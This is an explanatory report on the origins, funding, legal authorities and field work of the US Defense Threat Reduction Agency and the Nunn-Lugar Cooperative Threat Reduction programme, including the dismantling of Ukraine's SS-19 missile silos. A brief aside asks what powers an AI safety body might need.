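# The Defense Threat Reduction Agency and Cooperative Threat Reduction: joining research with field operations, and whether an AI safety body needs similar powers

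## What are DTRA and Cooperative Threat Reduction, and why were they joined?

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) is the part of the US Department of Defense that works against weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. It opened on 1 October 1998. It pays for research on detecting, surviving and destroying such weapons, sends inspectors abroad under arms control treaties, and advises military commanders. It holds two positions at once, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025). As a defence agency it has a long-term brief to reduce WMD threats around the world. As a combat support agency it has a legal duty to help commanders in operations. (Recent documents call its parent the Department of War.)

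Through Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), the United States pays to secure, dismantle or destroy weapons of mass destruction and related materials in other countries, with the agreement of the governments that hold them. Congress started the programme in December 1991, before DTRA, the agency that now runs it, existed. It is also called the Nunn-Lugar programme, after the two senators behind it, Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican.

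It is not obvious why one director should run both a research organisation with its own bomb-test ranges and a programme that pays to scrap bombers on foreign airfields. The reasons go back to the last weeks of the Soviet Union.

### What Nunn and Lugar feared

In November 1991 the Soviet Union still had about 27,000 nuclear warheads, and its central government was losing control. Hardliners had attempted a coup that August, and Ukraine was about to vote on independence. The warheads were in four republics that might soon be separate countries: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. On 25 November, Nunn and Lugar drew on a new Harvard study to describe three dangers to the Senate (*Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act*, Congressional Record, 1991). The weapons might be divided among new states in an unsafe and unstable way. Someone might seize, steal,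 sell or use one during the upheaval. Warheads, parts or know-how might also leak abroad and help other countries get a bomb.

Lugar worried most about the short-range weapons, such as nuclear artillery shells and mines, because there were so many and they were more widely scattered than the long-range missiles. Locks and procedures had prevented any unauthorised use for forty years, but nobody had designed them for a country in general disorder. Joseph Biden, then a senator for Delaware, saw another hazard in the thousands of scientists who had built and serviced the arsenal. The state was firing employees in large numbers, and some of those scientists might sell their skills to the highest bidder.

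The programme was possible because the Soviets shared the alarm about their weapons. Soviet officials visiting Washington had said they wanted American help to destroy nearly 15,000 warheads. They were short of storage sites, transport and dismantling plants. An aide to President Gorbachev had told US officials that the Soviet military would need 40 years to dismantle the arsenal with the means it had. The Soviet government therefore admitted that its weapons were a hazard, wanted to be rid of them and could not afford the work. Much of what CTR later managed to do depended on that uncommon combination.

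Nunn and Lugar attached their proposal to a bill on transferring spare American tanks to NATO allies. The Senate accepted the amendment by 86 votes to 8, and on 12 December it became law as Title II of the U.S. Congress' *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991* (1991). Congress allowed the President to help destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons, to help transport, store, disable and safeguard them before destruction, and to help set up verifiable safeguards against their spread. The law said the programme "shall be limited to cooperation" with the Soviet Union, its republics and their successors, and it gave American officials no power to enter a foreign base uninvited or to take a weapon away.

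The money came with conditions. Before any of it went to a recipient, the President had to certify that the recipient was committed to six things:

- investing substantially in the dismantling itself;
- forgoing military modernisation beyond legitimate defence needs, and not replacing the WMD it destroyed;
- keeping material from old warheads out of new ones;
- helping the United States to verify the destruction;
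- complying with arms control agreements;
- observing human rights, including the protection of minorities.

Biden thought the list of conditions was illogical. He argued that the United States should take any chance to dismantle the Soviet arsenal, whatever the recipient's record on human rights or treaties. The verification condition had a practical effect that the others lacked, because it gave Americans a claim to see the work they were paying for.

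### Why the money came out of the defence budget

Twelve days before the vote, the idea appeared to have failed. Nunn and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House of Representatives, had put a larger package of Soviet aid into the annual defence authorisation bill, but Nunn had to withdraw it on 13 November. The Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon's Bill* attributes the defeat to both parties. Conservative Republicans disliked the aid, and Democratic leaders were accusing President Bush of neglecting needs at home, a theme that had just won Harris Wofford an upset Senate election in Pennsylvania.

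The version that passed was narrower. The sponsors had dropped humanitarian aid and the retraining of Soviet soldiers and arms workers, so it covered only the weapons. Using Pentagon money answered the complaint that the funds were needed at home. Nunn told the Senate that no money would come from domestic programmes, and that "it is not foreign aid, it is self-defense". Robert Byrd, who chaired the committee that controls spending, had voted against most foreign aid for years, and he made a point of telling his constituents in West Virginia that this was not foreign aid. There was also a real strategic argument. The United States was spending $291 billion a year on defence, largely to deter the Soviet arsenal, and the Senate proposal would have used about one-sixth of one percent of that.

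Congress was also days from adjourning, and only one suitable spending bill was still open, an emergency measure for disaster relief and the costs of the Gulf War. That measure, the U.S. Congress' *H.J.Res.157* (1991), let the Secretary of Defense transfer up to $400 million from money the department already had (the Senate had proposed $500 million). The money could come from operations and maintenance, the account that pays for running the forces, or from the department's working capital. The transfer was not to reduce military readiness, and Title II barred taking money from training or depot maintenance that the Secretary judged essential to readiness. Budget law at the time set separate ceilings for different kinds of spending, and Congress insisted that this programme count against the defence ceiling. It also told the President to encourage repayment in oil, minerals or industrial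 goods.

Taking money from existing accounts started the programme quickly, but spending lagged. Seven months later, Congress's auditors found in the GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992) that shortage of funds had not been a problem and that most of the $400 million had not yet been assigned to specific projects. American officials were busy negotiating the agreements that had to come before the spending. By November 1993 the awkward transfers had ended, and the programme had its own $400 million line in the U.S. Congress' *FY94 Department of Defense Appropriations Act* (1993).

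Because the money came from the defence budget, Congress made the Defense Department the programme's manager. If the senators had passed it as foreign aid, it would probably have gone to the State Department, and the Pentagon would not have had it to merge into DTRA when it reorganised.

### What went into the new agency

A small Pentagon office ran CTR in its first years, with contracting officers and staff from the Defense Special Weapons Agency, the department's centre for research on what weapons do to their targets. Research and fieldwork were therefore loosely linked before anyone planned a merger, though more through contracts than through science.

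William Cohen became Secretary of Defense in January 1997. *Creating the Defense Threat Reduction Agency*, by the agency's official historians (Harahan and Bennett, 2002), traces his interest in WMD to a religious sect's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, which killed twelve people. In the summer of 1997 he asked his new deputy, John Hamre, to examine every part of the department that dealt with such weapons. As a result, Cohen announced on 7 November that three agencies would combine with the CTR office. The merger was one item in the Defense Reform Initiative, a plan to trim headquarters and adopt business practices.

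The Defense Special Weapons Agency had the scientific expertise. It descended from the military side of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb, and its staff had spent almost fifty years testing and analysing the effects of nuclear and other advanced weapons. It also tracked the US nuclear stockpile. Hamre credited it with "tremendous technical skills" but thought its outlook had not changed since the Cold War.

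The On-Site Inspection Agency brought field staff to the merger. The department had created it in January 1988 to inspect Soviet missile sites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and to escort Soviet inspectors around American ones. By 1998 it was working under nine treaties and agreements. It supplied the merged agency's largest directorate, whose 763 people included the Russian interpreters and linguists on whom the CTR managers came to rely. Hamre thought the inspection agency had the liveliest culture of the three agencies but too little technical expertise.

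The Defense Technology Security Administration, founded in 1985, reviewed applications to export weapons and sensitive technology and gave the Pentagon's view on each. In 1998 it handled more than 21,000 applications, and by October of that year it had a staff of 114. Hamre said it lacked technical depth and strategic vision, and that it spent its time on the "thankless" work of reviewing licences of all kinds when it should have concentrated on the ones that mattered for security.

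The CTR office brought money, a mandate from Congress and working relations with four governments. On opening day its directorate had 59 people in an agency with an authorised strength of 2,110, under 3 percent, but its $440 million for that year was nearly a quarter of the agency's budget of about $1.9 billion. The staff was small relative to the budget because CTR employees negotiated, wrote contracts and supervised, while contractors and host-country firms did the dismantling. Hamre also moved the department's six-person office for chemical and biological defence programmes into the new agency.

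### Was research joined to fieldwork on purpose?

The Department of Defense's *Defense Reform Initiative* supports the view that the merger it announced was an economy measure. One of its guiding principles was that headquarters should be "thinned, flattened and streamlined". Cohen said that combining agencies could cut their staff by 21 percent, and that folding smaller offices into them could cut those offices by 36 percent. Many of the people affected concluded that the merger was meant to save money. Hamre later regretted introducing the new agency as part of what he described to the historians as a "management reform parade", because all the talk afterwards was of downsizing.

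Hamre gives three reasons. First, the military services and commands treated the risk of terrorists getting chemical, biological or nuclear weapons as too hard a problem. Second, the department's work against the spread of WMD was scattered among offices that did not grow. Third, the department was losing nuclear expertise. After the Cold War ended and it disbanded Strategic Air Command, the bomber and missile force that had argued for nuclear programmes, the services stopped sending their best people to the weapons-effects agency, which had become what Hamre called a "sunset mission".

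The order of events supports him. Hamre and Jacques Gansler, the incoming head of acquisition, had picked the three agencies by late summer 1997 because each already dealt with WMD. Gansler said the reform package then looked like an ideal moment to create the agency. A large study that year by the Defense Science Board, the department's panel of outside advisers, had also called for a stronger biological and chemical science base and new international threat reduction programmes. The agency began with authority for 2,110 people, more than the nearly 2,000 planners had projected, although those figures don't show how many jobs its predecessors had already shed.

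Much of this comes from interviews that the founders gave to the agency's own historians around 2001, when they had an achievement to defend, so it should be treated with some caution. Better evidence comes from Hamre's remarks at an arms control conference in June 1998, four months before the agency opened, which Kozaryn reported for the armed forces' press service in *New Defense Threat Reduction Agency Takes the Lead*. Hamre gave both streamlining and strategy as reasons. Defence leaders had set out to slim the department, and in doing so they concluded that threat reduction would matter as much as any mission of the next decade and that they were badly organised for it. He was emphatic about the loss of interest in nuclear careers, saying, "We can't afford to lose our intellectual competence in dealing with it."

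The same speech gives reason to doubt that he meant to join the scientists to CTR in particular. He gave the agency three missions: maintaining the nuclear deterrent, where he placed the worry about lost expertise; countering chemical and biological weapons, where he wanted new thinking; and reducing the nuclear threat, which included both CTR and treaty inspection. He called the inspection agency the "root stock" onto which he would graft CTR, joining one field operation to another. He had already acted on this plan, telling Congress in March 1998 that the CTR offices would move into the inspection agency's building at Dulles airport outside Washington.

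Before the merger took effect, Hamre moved the programme that developed arms control technology from the weapons-effects agency to the inspectors, which put some researchers in the same organisation as the people who would use their equipment. Jay Davis, a nuclear physicist from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and DTRA's first director, told staff on opening day that they would have to work together more closely than their old agencies had ever required. He believed this would happen only if they worked in one place. But at the end of 2000 headquarters was at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, the inspectors were still at Dulles, and the technology developers were in Alexandria.

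That summer his deputy, Robert Bongiovi, concluded that the agency had one identity but "multiple personalities". A reorganisation then put most of the research staff into a single Technology Development Directorate, which was to supply both combat support and threat reduction, and left the CTR directorate unchanged. Two years after the merger, managers were still setting up a way to get research into the field. The research side's clearest early success had been in combat support rather than threat reduction. In the 1999 Kosovo campaign, the US Air Force used penetrating bombs and fuses that the agency had developed.

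The merger was meant to gather the department's WMD work in one institution with enough standing to attract talented people. The drive to cut headquarters gave Hamre the opportunity for it and shaped how everyone understood it. Joining research to CTR's fieldwork was more of a by-product, which the founders welcomed but which had few arrangements to support it at the start. The people with most to lose were also concerned about standing. Specialists in the nuclear community objected that their agency would lose its independence, and congressional staff that CTR, which they regarded as Congress's own programme, would lose prominence inside a larger body.

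### What it takes to act on a hazard

Whatever the founders intended, they put people who understood weapons under the same director as people with *operational authority* over them. Operational authority is the legal power to act on a hazard itself, rather than only study, test or report on it. It has five parts, and an organisation can hold some without the others.

| Part of operational authority | Example from DTRA's early years | Whose agreement it needed |
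|---|---|---|
| Funding work at a site someone else owns | Paying Ukrainian firms to destroy heavy bombers at Priluki air base | The host government's |
| Entering and inspecting | Visiting Russian missile sites under the INF Treaty | The host government's, given in advance by treaty |
| Taking custody, moving or destroying | Helping Russia to move warheads to central storage, with Russian officials in charge of them | The host government's |
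| Ordering a halt | Advising against an export licence | Not the exporter's; the licensing departments decided |
| Using force | Supplying bombs and targeting advice for the Kosovo air campaign | Not the target's; military commanders decided |

*Consent-based authority* is the power to fund work, enter a site or remove a hazard only with the owner's agreement. *Compulsory authority* is the power to enter, seize, stop or penalise without that agreement. DTRA's work in other countries has relied on consent. When it came close to compulsion, in export control and in war, it advised or equipped others who held the power. It also played a supporting role at home, where it planned, trained and ran exercises. "We're not the first responders," a DTRA official told a symposium on WMD emergencies in 2000, and a Pentagon colleague added that the department was there to support state and local authorities.

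CTR binds a host country less than an inspection treaty does. Each CTR project needs the host's consent, and the host can decline the next one. A state that ratifies an inspection treaty agrees once and then owes access for as long as the treaty lasts. Under the INF Treaty, the United States sent 540 inspection teams over thirteen years, and Moscow could not lawfully refuse any visit the treaty permitted. A government's consent is also separate from that of whoever runs the site. The company that owns an American chemical plant did not sign the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the US government did, so the government has to find a way to get international inspectors into the plant.

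Licences fall between consent and compulsion. In 1998 Congress ordered the Defense Department to monitor American companies that launched satellites with foreign partners, and DTRA took on the job. Its teams read the technical data, recommended changes to the licences, and then typically spent 30 to 45 days at the launch site. Each company had agreed to the monitors in the sense that it chose to apply for a licence. But it could not legally launch abroad without one, so its agreement was real only to the extent that it could do without the business. This was the closest the early agency came to putting government technical experts inside a private firm's operations.

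Government bodies that assess the risks of advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (until 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), mostly study and test. If they find something dangerous, should they have powers to act on it that they now lack? Would the companies' consent be enough, as governments' consent was for Nunn and Lugar, or would such a body need the power to compel them?

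## What money and legal powers does DTRA have for research and for fieldwork?

Congress pays for most of DTRA's work through three accounts, each with its own rules on what the money may buy and how soon the agency must commit it. The research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) account funds the agency's own science and technology. The operations and maintenance account funds its inspections, exercises and staff, and CTR has its own account.

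The figures below are in millions of dollars. The research figures come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) and the rest from its *Exhibit O-1* (2026). Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but the figures for it are the department's request of April 2026.

| Account and line | 2025 actual | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | Time to commit the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT&E: basic research | 14.9 | 15.5 | 15.1 | 2 years |
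| RDT&E: applied research | 166.4 | 149.4 | 157.3 | 2 years |
| RDT&E: advanced technology development | 400.0 | 374.5 | 509.2 | 2 years |
| RDT&E: systems development and demonstration | 23.7 | 24.4 | 16.7 | 2 years |
| RDT&E: other (prototypes, operational systems, management) | 32.8 | 18.7 | 11.6 | 2 years |
| **RDT&E total** | **637.8** | **582.4** | **709.8** | |
| Operations and maintenance: main line | 839.3 | 684.4 | 637.5 | 1 year |
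| Operations and maintenance: cyber | 52.7 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 1 year |
| **Cooperative Threat Reduction** | **296.1** | **282.8** | **221.3** | 3 years |
| **All three accounts** | **1,826.0** | **1,618.4** | **1,642.2** | |

Rounding explains the small differences between the lines and the totals. The table leaves out equipment purchases, which come from a separate procurement account.

The research budget lines range roughly from laboratory work to work closer to field use. Applied research covers new materials, devices and methods for detecting weapons, stopping their spread and verifying treaties, among other things. Advanced technology development, which accounts for 72 percent of the research request for 2027, builds the promising results into weapons, sensors and detection systems.

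According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the operations account pays for fieldwork, including the teams that inspect foreign sites under arms control agreements and the escorts who accompany foreign inspectors around American sites. It also pays for week-long courses and exercises on WMD emergencies for regional military commands, and for running 32 stations in the worldwide network that monitors sound and air for signs of nuclear explosions. Taking part in that network gives the United States data from another 274 stations and laboratories.

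DTRA's financial statements for fiscal 2025 give a net cost of operations of $1.874 billion, which is slightly more than the $1.826 billion in the table but measures something different. Net cost is the value of the resources the agency used up during the year, whichever year's budget they came from, minus what other bodies paid it for its services.

### Science that DTRA manages on another programme's budget

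The research total also leaves out the money for one of the five departments in DTRA's research directorate, which develops vaccines, treatments, diagnostic tests and detectors against chemical and biological weapons. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *DTRA Research and Development 101* (2026), this department leads such work for the entire military. Its money comes through the Chemical and Biological Defense Program instead of DTRA's research lines. That program has its own entry in budget volumes such as the Department of War's *Procurement, Defense-Wide* (2026).

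Congress gave DTRA $582.4 million for research in its own name in 2026, but the agency's staff direct a larger sum, and either figure is a reasonable measure of how much science DTRA does. This arrangement dates from the merger and limits what DTRA can decide alone. The department's scientists set their priorities to match the categories of a Pentagon official outside the agency. Moving money from vaccine research to a CTR project would mean taking it from a programme that DTRA does not own.

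### Why CTR money lasts longer

An agency "commits" money when it signs a contract or takes on another duty to pay. DTRA has one year to commit operations money, two years for research money and three for CTR money. It can therefore commit the $282.8 million that Congress provided for CTR in fiscal 2026 until the end of September 2028. It can pay bills on contracts already signed for another five years.

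One year is enough for salaries and regularly scheduled inspections. A project abroad can take longer because a foreign government has to agree to it, local officials have to issue permits, and Congress has to be notified. Negotiations with governments delayed most of the first year's spending.

Congress can also pass appropriations late. The President signed the fiscal 2026 appropriation on 3 February 2026, four months into the fiscal year. CTR's managers still had about 32 months to reach agreement with a host and sign the contracts, compared with about eight if they had been given one-year money.

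### Two dollars of research for each dollar of CTR

In 2025 DTRA had $2.15 of research money for every dollar of CTR money, and in 2026 it had $2.06. The 2027 request would raise this to $3.21 by increasing research money by 22 percent and cutting CTR money by 22 percent. The Department of War's *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026) attributes the CTR cut to new strategic priorities and a wish for allies to carry more of the burden. The total request for all the department's work with foreign forces, which the document covers, falls by 17 percent, somewhat less than the request for CTR.

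The ratio alone is weak evidence of the agency's priorities. CTR is only part of the fieldwork. If all the operations money is counted as fieldwork along with CTR, fieldwork came to $1,036 million in 2026 and research to $582 million. That overstates the fieldwork, since operations money also pays for headquarters. Adding the chemical and biological science would shift the balance back toward research. Costs also differ for reasons unrelated to priority, since testing a weapon against a buried bunker costs more than training customs officers.

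The change over time is stronger evidence, because the department defines the lines the same way each year. Advanced technology development would gain $135 million in 2027, more than the whole increase in research. That line mainly funds finding and maturing technology that can defeat an adversary's weapons. The main operations line would be 24 percent lower than in 2025. The department wants DTRA to put more into developing technology for war and less into work with other governments.

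CTR's share of the budget has also fallen over the longer term. It was nearly a quarter of DTRA's budget when the agency opened in 1998. It was about 17 percent of the three accounts in 2026 and would be 13 percent in 2027, though the 1998 total may not have covered quite the same things.

### Whom the research serves

DTRA's status as a combat support agency helps explain where its research money goes. American law requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, to report at least every two years on whether each combat support agency is ready to support forces in a war. Regional military commanders can therefore press DTRA for what they need, and the chairman checks whether they got it. DTRA also places staff with the commands. It describes its combat support role as developing and fielding solutions "in direct support of Joint Staff and Combatant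 Command requirements".

CTR has no customer of that kind. Its beneficiaries are foreign governments and, more diffusely, the American public. DTRA's rules allow it to choose advanced technology projects that meet a need of an international partner or of DTRA itself, as well as a commander's. But the department's priorities for counter-WMD technology, as DTRA lists them, are nearly all military. They include finding targets, attacking hardened and deeply buried sites, and disrupting the networks that produce and move weapons. One DTRA division develops ways to locate a weapon, reach it, seize it and make it safe.

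These tools are mostly for sites whose owners, unlike CTR hosts, have not agreed to a visit. Some of the equipment, such as radiation detectors, may be useful in both settings. But finding a hidden weapon from a distance is a different engineering problem from working at a site where the hosts provide access and an inventory.

### Technical reachback

The clearest organisational link between DTRA's laboratories and people in the field is *technical reachback*, a service in which specialists quickly answer technical questions from people away from headquarters. It has staff on duty at all hours and takes questions from the Secretary's office, the military commands and other parts of the US government.

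Suppose a commander has troops near a damaged chemical plant and wants to know where a leak would drift. The commander's staff send the question to the reachback team, whose analysts can run a computer model of how a plume spreads through the air and explain what the result means for the troops. They also have models for contaminated water, nuclear explosions, infectious disease and improvised bombs, and they answer questions before, during and after an operation. The team is also the technical hub for a joint centre that several federal agencies use to predict how hazardous releases will spread.

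Reachback belongs to the research directorate, so the people who answer the telephone work in the same organisation as those who commission the models. One applied research project also funds modelling, fast computing and decision tools specifically to support the reachback teams. When the models handle a question badly, the problem can therefore reach someone with a budget for improving them, although DTRA does not publish how often that happens.

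The link is limited because reachback supplies knowledge but has no authority over anyone who calls. DTRA's published list of reachback customers also does not single out CTR project teams. They may well use the service, but DTRA did not design it around them. Because the service was built for fast answers, it helps less with CTR's slower questions, such as whether a host country's plan for destroying a stockpile will still be safe in three years.

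### Where research and fieldwork sit in the agency

At the end of September 2025, DTRA had nine directorates, including one for Research and Development and another for Cooperative Threat Reduction. The On-Site Inspection and Building Capacity directorate included the treaty inspectors and the staff who trained foreign partners. Operations and Integration supported the military commands. The other five dealt with the nuclear force, strategy, contracts, information technology and personnel.

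Research and CTR thus shared a director and a contracting office, but each had its own chief and funding. A CTR manager could not order the scientists to make a new instrument. The research directorate has an integration division that handles customers' requests and cooperation with foreign scientists, so a manager can send a request there.

DTRA changed this structure on 1 October 2025, when it adopted J-codes, the numbered divisions of an American joint military staff (J3, for example, is usually operations). Its financial report for 2025 mentions the change briefly and leaves the description to the next year's edition. The research briefing of January 2026 still shows a Research and Development directorate with its own director, all five departments and reachback, so the change seems not to have broken up the research side. It is less clear where CTR now sits. The new labels fit an agency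 that increasingly presents itself as serving military commands, but they are weak evidence of how its people work together.

### What Congress lets CTR do

The law behind CTR has changed a good deal since 1991. In December 2014 Congress passed Public Law 113-291, which repealed more than a dozen sections of older legislation and put the programme's rules into a single chapter of the U.S. Code, *Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction* (title 50, chapter 48).

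The chapter allows the Secretary of Defense to run a programme with foreign countries that helps to eliminate, move and store weapons safely and prevents the spread of weapons, materials and know-how. The Secretary may work with civilian ministries as well as armed forces, which matters a great deal for biology because dangerous samples are often in public health or veterinary laboratories. The Department of War now divides the work into biological threat reduction, proliferation prevention, nuclear security, chemical security, and the transport, elimination and disposal of weapons. The Secretary may provide equipment, goods and services for a project, but not cash. In practice, DTRA hires contractors and the host country receives the completed work, such as a fence, a laboratory or the dismantling of a missile.

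**Approving a new country.** The budget line for CTR is still labelled "FSU Threat Reduction", for the former Soviet Union. Before spending on a new threat outside that region, the Secretary of Defense must make a formal determination, with the Secretary of State's agreement, under the U.S. Code section *Use of funds for certain emergent threats or opportunities*. Unlike the 1991 certification, which was about the recipient's conduct, the determination covers, among other things, whether the work would help with a critical new proliferation threat or a long-standing goal, and whether the Defense Department is the agency best able to do it. Former Soviet states are exempt from this step, and Congress does not vote on each country.

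The Secretary of State has a substantive role because CTR staff work in countries where American diplomats have other business, and a weapons project can disrupt that business or get caught up in it. The Defense and State Departments must therefore both agree to the work before the host country decides whether to accept it.

**Telling Congress.** At least 15 days before committing CTR money, the Secretary must tell the congressional defence committees what the programme will do, how much it will commit, and which other agencies or private groups will take part. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3711*, a summary of the law, notes that the Secretary can skip this if an earlier notice gave those details. Congress lengthened the wait to 45 days in December 2016 and cut it back to 15 a year later. The Secretary must also give notice and wait a similar period before using the money for a purpose Congress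 did not specify or exceeding an amount it set. The committees cannot veto the spending in either case, but members who dislike a project can object during the 15 days or reduce the next year's money.

The contents list printed with the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the chapter includes four restrictions on the programme. The first rules out spending on certain purposes, including housing, job retraining and environmental restoration, which keeps the programme focused on weapons, as it was in 1991. The second requires on-site managers for some projects. The third withholds money until a project has certain permits, and the fourth restricts work with Russia. The Secretary must also send Congress yearly certifications.

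**Contributions from others.** The Secretary may accept money for CTR from "any person", a term that takes in foreign governments and international organisations, under the U.S. Code's *Use of contributions to Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*. The Secretary of State has to agree here too. This allows an ally to pay for part of a project without setting up its own contractors and legal agreements. The Treasury keeps the contributions in a separate account. For the funding period from 2023 to 2026, that account carried no uncommitted balance into fiscal 2026, so there was no reserve of allied money in it to soften a cut. (Donors may have given money earlier that DTRA had already committed.)

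**Urgent cases.** Ordinary contracting and spending rules can be too slow if, say, a government suddenly loses control of a chemical store. The U.S. Code's *Authority for urgent threat reduction activities* lets the Secretary spend up to 15 percent of a year's CTR funds "notwithstanding any other provision of law". That limit was $42.4 million for 2026 and would be $33.2 million under the 2027 request.

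Where a functioning government exists, the Secretary of Defense must first find in writing that the threat is urgent, that some laws would get in the way, and that the spending is necessary, according to PolicyRisk's *Authority for Urgent Threat Reduction Activities*. The Secretary of State also has a role in the decision. A separate provision covers ungoverned areas.

This is the broadest power in the chapter, but it lets the Secretary set aside only American laws, such as those on how the government awards contracts. The chapter does not override another country's right to refuse, and Congress has no power to do so. In ungoverned areas there may be no government to ask, but the provision covering them only gives permission to spend. Someone still has to control the ground and let the team in, or soldiers have to take it, and the United States would need some other authority to send them.

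### What DTRA can do about a hazard itself

DTRA's most secure operational authority is its power to pay for work on someone else's site. It has a dedicated account, a standing law and three years to commit the money. Checks on this power in Washington can delay a project for weeks. Getting the host's agreement can take much longer, and DTRA cannot force it.

DTRA trains, equips and controls the American inspection teams, but its right to enter a site comes from the agreement governing each inspection. In fiscal 2025, for example, it reported inspection and escort work under an agreement with Russia on shut-down plutonium reactors. In the United States, the agency more often hosts inspections than conducts them. It escorts international inspectors around a chemical weapons plant in Kentucky to ensure that they see what the treaty entitles them to see and that the United States keeps its own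 rights.

DTRA helps move and destroy weapons abroad, a role the CTR law calls "facilitating" their elimination. It provides the equipment and contractors, but someone else owns the weapons until they are destroyed. DTRA has firmer responsibilities for the US arsenal, which its own government owns. For that arsenal, it tracks nuclear weapons and manages certain code materials.

DTRA only equips and advises those who use force. Its engineers test weapons against buried targets, and its specialists advise commanders on what to strike and how.

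DTRA's power to order a halt is its weakest, even inside its own department. It sends teams, some of them acting as attackers, to test the defences of critical military sites and networks. The teams recommend fixes, but senior officials decide whether to repair, reduce or accept each weakness. The export licence reviewers have since left DTRA. Their agency, the Defense Technology Security Administration, is separate again, with $38.3 million of its own in 2026.

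DTRA can stop its own part of a project abroad. For some large projects in the former Soviet Union, the on-site manager's duties include suspending American participation if the other side misses an agreed step. Suspension can hurt a host that wants the money or equipment, but it has little effect on one that would be content to keep the weapons, and the hazard remains.

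## How does a dismantlement project work, and what has the programme achieved?

During the 1990s Ukraine, with American help, dismantled a force of 130 SS-19 missiles and blew up their silos. The Defense Nuclear Agency, a forerunner of DTRA, ran the American side. The project was the first in which American officials took responsibility for planning and managing the destruction of a whole missile force, and they reused its methods in Russia and Kazakhstan. *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014) describes it in detail. Harahan was DTRA's senior historian and admires the people involved, but he is candid about the delays.

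The missiles belonged to the 43rd Rocket Army, which had passed from Soviet to Ukrainian control. Each could carry six nuclear warheads to most targets in the United States. The silos were spread across the countryside in 13 regiments of ten, and each regiment had a launch control centre deep underground.

### Agreeing on the work

An *umbrella agreement* between the United States and a host country sets the legal terms for all CTR work there. For example, it exempts American equipment from customs duty and lets the United States check how the host uses what it receives. To start a particular kind of work, the Defense Department also signs an implementing agreement with one of the host's ministries. As GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) explains, this agreement sets out the type and amount of help, and later amendments add money.

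Ukraine decided what needed doing and in what order, and in November 1993 its cabinet approved a national plan that put the SS-19 missiles first. Ukrainian and American officials had spent ten days in Kiev that October listing the equipment the job required, including railway cranes, cutting tools and all-terrain vehicles. On 5 December the two countries signed an implementing agreement that included the list. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send its warheads to Russia, which would supply fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations in return.

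### Emptying the silos

The rocket army removed the missiles itself, and each silo took eight days. Technicians detached the warheads on the first day, drained the toxic fuel and oxidiser over the next three, and took out sensitive equipment over the following two. On the seventh day a crane lifted the missile out, and on the eighth a convoy drove it to the main missile base. Military trains took the warheads to Russia, and the last train left on 31 May 1996.

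Most of the American equipment arrived late. By the spring of 1995 the army had deactivated half its SS-19 regiments and sent more than half its warheads to Russia, but was still waiting for most of the machinery. American managers had trouble buying and shipping it. Ukrainian customs officers and local tax collectors then held up what arrived, in a few cases for over a year, despite the exemption in the umbrella agreement. Ukraine's rules also required 45 days of training for anyone who worked at a missile site. A new defence minister removed most of these obstacles in 1996, with an order on access, a cabinet decree on taxes and a settlement with the customs service.

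### Destroying the silos

At first CTR mostly bought and shipped equipment. In November 1994 the two defence ministers agreed that an American company should manage the elimination of the silos. Negotiators spent months defining the job and signed a further implementing agreement in June 1995. In September Bechtel, a construction and engineering firm, won the $25 million contract. It covered 130 silos, 13 command posts and two training silos, along with the fences, cables, pipes and buildings around them.

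Ukraine insisted that its own firms do most of the physical work. Russia still had SS-19s in service, and the Ukrainian parliament had barred the government from revealing sensitive details about them. General Vladimir Mikhtyuk, who commanded the rocket army, also wanted Bechtel's subcontractors to hire his former officers, because the work was dangerous and only they had experience of it. American procurement rules required open competition, which was unfamiliar to Ukrainian ministries. In the end licensed firms competed for the work, and the winners hired former rocket officers.

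At each site, a crew removed the steel blast door and cut it up for scrap, stripped out the remaining steel and blew up the launch tube to a depth of at least six metres. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the US-Soviet agreement to cut long-range nuclear weapons, required crews to leave the hole open for 90 days so that satellites could photograph it. They then filled it with rubble, covered it with soil and restored the land to fields or forest. A crew usually spent 40 to 44 days on one site. The American, Russian and Ukrainian defence ministers set off the first explosion together in January 1996 and returned in June to plant sunflowers there. The crews destroyed 60 silos that year, 50 in 1997 and the last 20 in 1998.

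Bechtel's programme manager estimated that 98 percent of the workers were Ukrainian. American officials negotiated the agreements, chose the main contractor and settled disputes. John Connell, the American manager for Ukraine, insisted that subcontractors have licences and follow Bechtel's safety and accounting rules, and that Bechtel pay them promptly. DTRA's managers had a similar role a decade later. GAO found that they supervised contractors through weekly telephone calls and regular site visits. CTR teams made 165 trips to partner countries in 2004, up from 70 in fiscal 2001.

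The last step is to check what became of the equipment. In Ukraine, American and Ukrainian officials inspected each delivery and signed a letter transferring it to the defence ministry. The ministry lent the equipment to Bechtel for the silo work and then took it back. The United States keeps the right to check for a period after the project ends, according to DTRA's *Fiscal Year 2016 Budget Estimates* (2015). DTRA completed such checks in Cameroon and Vietnam in fiscal 2025.

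### What the totals count

DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives the results up to 31 May 2013, by which time most of the dismantling in the former Soviet Union was over. The Ukrainian SS-19 silos make up about a quarter of the silos it counts.

| | Held in the former Soviet Union and Albania, about 1994 | Eliminated under CTR by 31 May 2013 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads "deactivated" | 13,300 | 7,616 | 57% |
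| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 63% |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 60% |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 | 45% |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 67% |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles | 906 | 906 | 100% |
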